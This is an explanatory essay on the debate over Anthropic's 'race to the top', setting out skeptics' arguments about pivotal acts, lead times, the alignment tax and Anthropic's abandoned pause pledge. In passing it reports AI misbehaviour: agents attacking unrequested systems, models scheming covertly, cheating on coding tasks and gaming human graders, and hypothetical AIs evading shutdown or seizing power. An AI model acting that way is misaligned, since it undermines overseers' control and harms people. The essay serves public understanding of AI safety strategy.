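# Why MIRI and LessWrong skeptics doubt that careful AI labs can make the whole industry safe

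## The race to the top and the people who doubt it

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do any intellectual work a person can, and then AI that far outperforms people, which the field calls superintelligence. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives the most developed reason for doing so. It argues that a company that takes the danger seriously and also succeeds commercially can get less careful rivals to meet its standards. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls this a "race to the top".

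Suppose one company learns how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what the company intends. The method adds six months of work and makes the finished system a little less useful. Four rivals are a few months behind. The race-to-the-top theory has to explain why they would use the method when they could skip it and reach the market first.

Supporters of the race to the top answer that customers, recruits, public opinion and eventually the law would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubt it. So do many contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and to its technical companion, the Alignment Forum. Many of them add that the example makes the industry look better than it is, since no company has such a method.

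The rivals in the example are *frontier developers*, companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The first company's *lead* is the number of months it is ahead of the next. The *alignment tax* is the extra work and lost usefulness that come from making a system safe, compared with building it without that care.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) divides the task in two. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would still be good if something very powerful carried it out to the letter. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system, which MIRI regards as the more fundamental difficulty. Developers train a modern AI on its observable behavior rather than writing goals into its code, so it can learn to pass an ethics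 test without acquiring the values the test is meant to detect.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of AI capability. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into AI Safety Levels. According to MIRI, Anthropic associated the fourth level with systems that can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

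### How a careful company is supposed to lift the others

In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its company values and says that "the market agrees". The reasoning is that businesses don't want an AI model that invents results or ignores instructions, so a developer that fixes these faults wins customers, and its competitors have to fix them too. This works for faults that customers can see. It helps less with a model that behaves well only while it is too weak to do anything else, the case that worries MIRI most.

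Amodei's own version of the race to the top gives more weight to other pressures. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a middle way between leaving the technology to authoritarian states and building it recklessly, which is to prove that careful development can pay, so that companies start to compete on safety. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explained how this competition would work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Good practices attract the best engineers, which pushes rivals to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

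Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits, he writes, chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one. After a few such messages, the other companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is scattered and mostly unspoken. He also rejects the common misreading that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

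Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a more guarded case in 2023, disclosing that his wife is Anthropic's president. He imagined a lab that is only moderately competitive but much more concerned about alignment than its peers. Such a lab could earn money for alignment research and develop security and governance practices, which others could copy far more easily than invent. It could also give safety-minded people the experience and standing to be influential later in government or at rival firms.

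Karnofsky also described how a voluntary policy might turn into law. In his scenario, several leading labs commit to a rough standard, such as not deploying a model that can spread by itself unless there is strong evidence that it is secure and aligned. Refusing to sign then starts to look odd, and the holdouts have more trouble attracting staff and customers. A small profession of auditors and test designers grows up around the standard. When governments decide to regulate, they hire from that profession and copy its rules. Karnofsky granted that companies could get around the early standards, but thought that even weak ones change behavior.

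Critics concede parts of this argument. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long and mostly hostile analysis, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

In a 2025 LessWrong thread, a commenter defending Anthropic put total spending at $200 billion on AI capabilities and $0.1 billion on AI safety. If those sums rose to $210 billion and $1 billion, capabilities spending would grow by 5 percent and safety spending would grow tenfold. The commenter found it hard to believe that the world would survive with the smaller budgets but not with the larger ones. Another participant disagreed that alignment lacks money. On this view, the field needs a series of insights, each depending on an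 earlier one, and two decades of work have produced few of them. The best hope is then that somebody stops capabilities research, and any company that speeds it up leaves less time. The commenter's figures are rough, and the proportions favor Anthropic only if alignment research benefits from extra funding about as much as capabilities research does, which is the central point in dispute.

Supporters also admit drawbacks. Karnofsky called helping AI labs the trickiest item on his list of interventions and the one with the largest downside. He observed that until AI systems are actually dangerous, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast now to matter later, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will ever stop making that argument. He answered the worry about speed by assuming that a careful lab could avoid releasing anything more advanced than what others had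 already released. Amodei now argues instead that the race to the top works to some extent for a follower but best for the leading company, and he grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough, either. In his September essay, he acknowledged a commercial race to the bottom and called on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities. One of his two reasons was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In November he proposed legislation, but he still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". So the two sides agree that governments have to act. They disagree about how much governments must do, and about whether a careful company at the front reduces or increases the danger in the meantime.

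### Who the skeptics are

MIRI has thought about the problem the longest. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote that its main research push of the previous years had "largely failed". MIRI has since put policy and public communication first.

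MIRI now considers extinction the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Its research leadership puts the probability above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively. MIRI argues that a system that can finish long and difficult tasks must be good at getting around obstacles, including people who want to switch it off or change its goals. Training does not reliably produce the goals developers want, and the substitutes it produces fit the training but later lead to unwanted behavior, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar that served them well until they invented junk food. Engineers normally find such faults by trial and error, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence could be the last. If all this is right, a race to the top spreads safety practices that do not work.

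Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says company leaders excuse their part in the race by arguing that they cannot stop it but can run it more safely than others. He is unsure whether that excuse is ever good enough, but he is confident that anyone who relies on it is obliged to do everything possible to "change the circumstances", and he thinks Anthropic falls short of that.

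Opinion inside MIRI varies. According to notes and comments on the 2024 account, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humans at their current level of intelligence should not attempt alignment, and should first find ways to enhance their own cognition. Some colleagues were much more hopeful. One of them, Lisa Thiergart, expected more in the short term from influencing decision makers at the labs than from regulation, a view closer to Karnofsky's than to Yudkowsky's.

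Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he writes that the company is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach. If they go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone". He guesses that the second case is more likely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's "top" "still woefully inadequate" and argues that the company is drawing its rivals into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety. Since Amodei admits that the safety race also works when a company is behind, Mowshowitz sees little reason to run the other one. He likes the story about recruits but warns that candidates may name the practices they think Anthropic wants to hear about,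 which could mislead rivals about what engineers care about.

Other skeptics, prominently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worry less about the technical problem than about what money and competition do to a company. Samin, in *Anthropic employees* (2025), charged that Anthropic had lobbied against making safety frameworks mandatory, and that it was unclear whether the company cared about its stated mission. A lab employee replied by distinguishing a law that requires every developer to have a safety framework from one that also fixes its contents, a difference Samin's charge had overlooked. The employee favored the first kind of law but thought that writing the ideas of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake.

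Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the late summer of 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh accuses nobody of bad faith but argues that good intentions cause the harm. In this account, employees who believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good come to see keeping it ahead as an altruistic duty, and they can more easily justify compromises on safety that serve that goal. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic first doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. This is one former employee's reading, but it describes the drift that Karnofsky had feared and undercuts his assumption that a careful lab would limit its pace.

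People who doubt the race to the top can favor different remedies. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's November essay as a step in the right direction. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also puts a worldwide pause first, but objects to the growing belief on LessWrong that each careful company must stop whatever its rivals do. If a pause proves impossible, Alexander wants careful companies to be ahead so they can use their lead for alignment research.

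### Two ways of lagging

People in this dispute use the word "laggard" in two senses. A developer can lag in safety, by testing less, spending less on alignment and releasing sooner, or in capability, with its best model months or years behind the strongest one. It can lag in one without lagging in the other. For example, the company with the most powerful model could also be the most careless. The skeptics' argument concerns developers that lag in safety, whatever their capability, so the word is best kept for them.

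Capability still matters, because it determines how much time careful companies have. Alexander's fallback depends on it. If careful companies are six months ahead of the nearest careless one, they have six months to do alignment research with systems on the brink of superintelligence. But Lifland wants years of slowdown, and he notes that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. The pressures Amodei describes also affect a state project much less than a company that competes with Anthropic for engineers and customers.

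### The argument in outline

Taken together, the skeptics' case has four steps:

1. The least careful developer decides the outcome, because a single misaligned superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, however safe the others are.
2. Nobody has a method to share. The best current practice would not align a superintelligence, so copying it would not help.
3. Competition stops safety from spreading, since whoever pays the alignment tax risks falling behind whoever does not.
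4. Therefore everyone must stop, under an agreement that governments enforce.

Few skeptics put equal weight on all four steps. MIRI relies most on the lack of a method, and one staff member wrote in a comment under the 2024 account that without that premise the case for government intervention would seem much less pressing. Mowshowitz's verdict also depends on it. The complaints of Samin and Zarkesh would still apply if a method were found, because they concern whether a company under commercial pressure would pay to use it. The call for everyone to stop also assumes that governments can bring about a worldwide stop, which the other steps do not establish. Amodei denies that they can, and Alexander is unsure enough to want a second plan.

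## The argument that the least careful developer decides the outcome

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning for the first step in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of more than forty points about why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, to kill everyone. In points 3 to 7, he argues from the danger of a single mistake to the conclusion that whoever first builds a safe and powerful AI must use it to stop everybody else from building an unsafe one.

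The argument assumes a low standard of safety. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

### One critical try, then five more developers

Point 3, which MIRI also stresses, is that developers get one "critical try" at running a system that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design molecular machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. Developers can experiment with weaker systems as much as they like, but what they learn has to work the first time they run a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and could retry after every failure.

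Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who developed the training from human feedback used in ChatGPT, agrees with Yudkowsky that there is one critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky goes from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, including toy models of alignment failure. He worries that nothing forces a company to learn before pushing ahead, since it can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. The outcome then depends on how careful each developer chooses to be.

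Some early failures may also be survivable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) lists reasons why a misaligned AI might act before it was strong enough to win. The AI might expect its developer to replace it soon, overestimate its chances, or want much less than world control. A failed attempt would warn developers, but some might ignore the warning.

Point 4 adds a deadline. The chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so building a dangerous system takes a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argues that the large developers could postpone the deadline by all holding back, but that removing it would require a complete stop to hardware and software progress worldwide.

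Yudkowsky argues in point 5 that a careful lab can't solve this problem by building only systems too weak to do harm. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but wouldn't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's figures of two years and five developers are guesses, and elsewhere in the list the careless rival arrives after six months, a year or three years. He chose Facebook AI Research as the careless rival because he thought in 2022 that its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety, but the argument applies to any capable and careless developer. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* (2025), a page in the online supplement to his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses Elon Musk's company xAI as its example. It reproduces a July 2025 headline about xAI's chatbot winning a Defense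 Department contract while its most advanced version still identified as Adolf Hitler.

The argument assumes that a careless developer can also be a capable one, and the same page defends this assumption. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in very competitive industries.

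The least careful party may not have to train a frontier model. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. If a careful lab publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

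### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky concludes from these premises, in point 6, that the first developers to have AGI must perform a *pivotal act*, one that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is using tiny machines to find and burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but picked it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would take, and because he thinks all the known candidates lie outside what political debate treats as acceptable.

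In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a way to stop every rival using an AI too weak to be dangerous. If one existed, he reasons, people could probably perform it now without waiting for AI. They can't, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. So the AI has to do things that no human team could work out how to do, and such an AI is dangerous unless somebody has aligned it. Having GPT-4 post well-argued comments on Twitter would be "cool", he writes, but it wouldn't keep a competitor from finishing its own system.

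Being first does a careful lab little good unless it can align a dangerously capable system on the first try and then use that system against its competitors.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected that merely planning such an act is dangerous. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that if a lab meant to burn the world's GPUs, other labs would become desperate to get there first. The lab would also need employees willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might sneak the AI out on a thumb drive. His earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, predicted that a team with technology capable of such an act would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves.

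Critch accepts point 7, though, and proposes a *pivotal process* in which many companies and states each carry out part of the change. They might make the internet much more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking about the world dictatorship that would run these devices and the violence it would use on countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. Critch's proposal divides the work among many groups, but somebody still has to decide what happens to a country that refuses.

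### Five developers and their combined risk

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the leader can stop the others. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe with its own system. If every developer builds, and their failures are independent, the world survives only when all of them succeed. The chance of catastrophe is therefore

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the developers.

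The first row of the table has five developers with invented risks of causing a catastrophe: 1 percent for a careful lab, 5 percent for each of two middling companies and 20 percent for each of two careless ones. The chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.572, which leaves a 42.8 percent chance of catastrophe. Each later row makes one change to the first.

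| Invented case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five build | 42.8% |
| The careful lab becomes perfectly safe | 42.2% |
| The two careless developers improve to 5 percent | 19.4% |
| The careful lab goes first and, if it succeeds, has an even chance of preventing the others from building | 21.9% |

Making the careful lab's system perfectly safe barely reduces the total risk, because that system was never the main danger. Raising the two worst developers to the middling standard cuts the total by more than half. A lab's own safety record is therefore weak evidence of how safe the world is. This isn't an argument against the race to the top, since its supporters also expect a careful lab to do much of its good by changing what rivals do.

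In the last row, the developers are no more careful than before, but a leader that succeeds stops the others half the time. The leader has a 1 percent chance of failing. If it succeeds but doesn't stop the others, their combined risk of 42.2 percent remains. The total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.422, or 21.9 percent. If the leader could stop the others every time, the total would drop to the leader's own 1 percent. Stopping them about 56 percent of the time would reduce the risk as much as reforming both careless developers.

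The skeptics' case depends heavily on the claim that a leading lab can't protect the world. Defenders of careful labs can rely as heavily on the assumption that it can, sometimes without noticing. In the June 2026 discussion of *When AI builds itself*, a commenter remarked that Anthropic can justify its behavior just by supposing that it has better alignment techniques than its competitors and cares more about alignment. This justification works if the careful lab's system takes the place of a careless lab's. If the careless lab still builds its system a few months later, the world faces the risks of both.

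### Whether a safe leader can protect the rest

Christiano thinks it is unrealistic to expect aligned AI to help through one decisive act. Aligned systems could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned ones, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. No single contribution has to be decisive, since each one makes careless developers a little less dangerous or a little easier to stop.

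He also doubts that one AI with overwhelming powers will appear in a world otherwise like today's. He argues that by the time any system can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will have either transformed research and development or killed people by more ordinary means.

Christiano prefers ordinary politics to a pivotal act. A lab strong enough to restrict the world's computers by force could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. Persuading governments to impose the restriction would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He concedes that a policy of not building powerful AI would need international coordination of a kind that has often failed.

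One reply is that attacking may be easier than defending. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust the good ones enough and resources would be short. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve this. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing all AGI or relying on friendly AIs that humans can no longer correct.

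*The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, includes models that help show how much a lead matters. They depend on how long an attack takes to develop, how long the defense takes, and how far the defender is behind the attacker. A careful lab with a six-month lead can have a defense ready in time if it takes up to six months longer to develop than the attack. Nobody knows whether six months would be enough, because that depends on weapons that don't exist yet. The paper also suggests that several superintelligences would be safer than one, because humans would be less likely to lose power altogether. If that is right, even a successful pivotal act could leave people worse off.

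Christiano's gradual defenses need time to build up, and he seems to have become less confident that there will be enough. A participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano gave only a 40 percent chance to a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The same participant thought Christiano's predictions had been somewhat better than Yudkowsky's overall.

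Some writers expect trouble even if every developer solves alignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) assumes the first AGIs will do what their owners tell them. As these systems spread, every owner has to fear the others, because whoever first orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack will probably win. A commenter pointed out that if a first strike can win, a pivotal act must be feasible too. Herd replied that such an act could still be bloody, so decent people would put it off and the worst owner might well move first. The nearest precedent is the nuclear standoff, which the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers. After the discussion, Herd thought the first groups to control AGI would probably see the danger and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

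Nielsen also expects other parties to build superintelligence after the first aligned one, some with conflicting intentions, unless a single organization rises to totalitarian dominance. In this version of the argument, the dangerous developer may be fully competent at alignment but have terrible aims.

### Nobody has a method to share

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument that doesn't depend on laggards. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* (2025), another page of their supplement, they answer no, because present techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend. The operators at Chernobyl had a reactor that physicists understood and safety manuals that they neglected. AI engineers, they argue, have no such manual, because nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to write one. In their view, it therefore doesn't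 matter who wins, since an AI doesn't acquire its developers' preferences just because they built it.

The two of them use this no-method argument alongside the laggard argument. On their page on reckless companies, they write that no team could build a superintelligence with anything like modern methods without causing a catastrophe, and that even if one could, an AI company would almost unavoidably mishandle it. It is consistent to hold one view and keep the other as a fallback, but the two depend on different facts.

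The formula assumes that each developer's chance of failure is independent of the others'. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, they all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance, again an invented figure, that present methods can't work for anyone. The risk is then at least 90 percent whether one company builds a superintelligence or five do, even if all of them are careful.

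A shared cause can also make the laggard argument stronger. Suppose that an alignment method exists and that each developer can handle alignment up to some level of difficulty. With the invented risks from before, the careful lab fails only in the hardest 1 percent of cases, and the careless developers fail in the hardest 20 percent, which include all of the careful lab's failures. Total risk is then exactly 20 percent, and the least careful developers alone determine it. Making the careful lab perfect would not change the total, but reducing the two careless developers' risk to 5 percent would cut it to 5 percent.

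Evidence against one argument can therefore fail to weaken the other. If researchers found a reliable method, the no-method argument would be wrong, but careless developers might still not use it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect everyone to die even if every company adopted the practices of the most careful lab, although the laggard argument would then no longer apply.

### The case for ordinary methods

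The LessWrong post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a direct reply to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but not that it is more than 98 percent likely. Its main empirical point is that obedience seems to carry over well to new situations. When researchers trained models to follow instructions using only narrow material, such as questions in English, the models also followed instructions in other languages and in programming.

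Under the post's more modest plan, developers need an AI that they can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert a year, and they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They then ask that AI to build a successor that they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. A weaker AI can check a stronger one by using many copies of itself to grade one piece of work, or by setting it forecasting problems from historical data and withholding the answers. Running at ten times human speed, 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher could do more in months than the field has done so far.

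Critics in the comments answered that the plan assumes an AI that already follows instructions reliably, and that building one is most of the problem. One noted that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. The same critic supposed that each handover had a 98 percent chance of preserving alignment. At that rate, the chance that alignment survives every handover falls below half after 35 of them. Alignment research is also hard to check. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand only appeared to hold a ball, and the human graders couldn't tell. An AI might similarly learn to produce alignment plans that look convincing but wouldn't work.

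Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued against the plan in their book, saying that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such a system before solving alignment. The post answers that many agents doing year-long research tasks might solve it together, and that an AI trained to follow instructions on such tasks has no obvious reason to stop following them on similar ones.

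Experiments with current models haven't settled this. A researcher who had tested models for *scheming*, meaning covert pursuit of their own aims, reported in the comments that some took covert actions for misaligned reasons, even after the team had worked hard to rule out confusion as the cause. Known countermeasures made these actions rarer but didn't eliminate them. The researcher also mostly agreed that current models don't scheme consistently.

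In 2022, Christiano thought that nobody knew how hard alignment is, partly because society had put very little effort into it. He didn't take MIRI's failures as strong evidence that it is hard, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. *Success without dignity* likewise gives humanity a nontrivial chance of success even without surprising new insights, and concludes that any improvement helps. These replies weaken the claim that doom is nearly certain more than they weaken the case for alarm. The LessWrong post finds the book's arguments compatible with a takeover risk of 10 to 90 percent, and a commenter thought that even 50 percent would justify an effort on the scale of the Second World War.

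If ordinary methods do work, the strength of the laggard argument depends on how much extra work they require. If normal training produces aligned AI, even careless developers would benefit. But if the plan works only when a developer patiently checks each generation before starting the next, those checks are an alignment tax, meaning extra work that a careless developer might skip.

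## Whether safety practices spread under competition

A leading developer can do safety work without falling behind a rival that skips it only if the delay from the work is no longer than the developer's lead.

Suppose T is six and L is three. Without any safety work, the leader would finish its system in month 12 and the rival in month 15.

| | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
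| Leader does the safety work | Leader month 18, rival month 21 | Leader month 18, rival month 15 |
| Leader skips it | Leader month 12, rival month 21 | Leader month 12, rival month 15 |

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival, and safety work takes six months. If only the leader does the work, it falls three months behind. If a rule requires both companies to do it, they both finish later, but the leader stays ahead.

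The race to the top can help even if a rival adopts only part of the leader's safety work. If the rival does four of the six months of safety work, it finishes in month 19, and the leader can do all six and still finish first. But a company can't easily use the same lead for two models, because if it uses its three-month lead on one, it starts the next with no lead over its rival.

Companies also have to guess how long their leads are. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has written that it is very hard to know what competitors' models can do, especially the ones they use only internally. A company that underestimates its lead will do less safety work than it has time for.

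### How long the leads are

Outside estimates of how far rivals trail the leader are rough. In a LessWrong discussion in April 2026, a commenter cited Ethan Mollick's estimate that xAI was seven months behind and Ryan Shea's that it was three. In the example above, a leader worried only about xAI could spend six months on safety work and stay ahead if Mollick is right, but not if Shea is. L is the leader's distance from the nearest rival that would skip the work, even if other rivals are closer.

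How far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models depends on the skill. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was far behind in mathematics and hacking. By October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). OpenAI had released a newer model by mid-November.

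This evidence doesn't give a precise L, but it suggests a lead of months rather than years on general tasks. A company with that lead could spend a few months on safety work without falling behind, but probably not a few years.

### Cheap measures and costly ones

For some safety work, T is close to zero or even negative. A business that uses an AI model to write software doesn't want it to fake test results, so a developer that fixes this fault gains customers and the money to move faster. Its competitors then have a selfish reason to fix it too. Measures that only reduce the risk of a catastrophe are at the other extreme. Customers would hardly notice if a developer guarded its model's weights against a foreign intelligence service, and they would dislike it if the developer decided not to train its next model.

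Many safety measures place a moderate burden on a company. For example, Anthropic built filters to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block innocent requests, which annoys customers. Karnofsky recalls that getting them to work took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick without something very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). So a written policy can get a company to accept a moderate burden. The RSP also contained a much more demanding promise.

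### The promise to pause

In the first version of the RSP, in 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could meet the matching safety standard. Anthropic could revise the policy, and it later added an exception under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

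Employees often described the promise as firmer than that. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

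Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3, released in February 2026. The company now publishes reports on the risks of its models, a roadmap of safety goals, and recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises to stop if it misses the goals.

Karnofsky led the revision and had argued for it for about a year. His most concrete reason was security. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years their models were reasonably likely to become capable enough that the old policy, as most people read it, would require the company to protect the weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company just as much. In the terms above, T was years and L was months.

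Karnofsky also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity and the public might not take it as a warning. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe or convince anyone that they are dangerous. He fears that a company that paused during that period would seem to be crying wolf.

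Karnofsky's last reason is that if admitting a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping work, employees would be under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the revision was a U-turn. Karnofsky describes it mainly as fixing a badly designed policy, but he also grants that slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure that the rest of the industry would slow down too.

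### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, and had made later agreements between labs and governments harder to reach. He gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. He also noted that version 3 went further than the old exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level first. Anthropic was now willing to reach that level first itself unless others made commitments of their own. He concluded that Anthropic now had only "statements of intent".

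He still credits the old policy with somewhat stronger safeguards at Anthropic, with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with giving California and New York an idea that they put into law. He regrets the loss of the pledge partly because he thinks that treating a breach as serious had done so much good.

Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He thinks the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking its promise. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, considers version 3 an improvement. But he writes that the early text and many employees' statements, including his own, made the policy seem far more ironclad than was justified and showed poor judgment. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the new emphasis on public reporting.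 He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

### Whether Yudkowsky foresaw it

Yudkowsky responded that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked people to note that he had been right to call it empty. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to later do something safe and expensive had backed out when the time came. The one exception he allowed was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for an ethics board. Yudkowsky said Google then broke its side of the deal.

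A LessWrong commenter asked where Yudkowsky had made this prediction. The commenter searched, with help from AI tools, and found no dated statement in which he called the RSP empty. The closest written evidence was MIRI's 2024 argument that tests of a model's capabilities can't prove it safe. This is weaker evidence, because a policy can be insufficient without being empty. The commenter compared such a policy to a vegan diet, which does something about animal suffering but is nowhere near enough to end it. By contrast, anyone can check Samin's doubts about Anthropic, which he published in November 2025.

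Habryka answered that he was at LessOnline, a 2024 gathering of LessWrong readers and writers, when Yudkowsky "pretty clearly made a bunch of predictions of this kind" in a long conversation with Anthropic staff. He said that more than thirty people were in the room and that others could confirm it. The commenter agreed that those who heard the predictions should give Yudkowsky credit, and offered to do so too if two or three of them wrote down what they remembered. People who weren't there still didn't know his exact words, how confident he had been, or what other forecasts he had made at the time, some of which may have been wrong.

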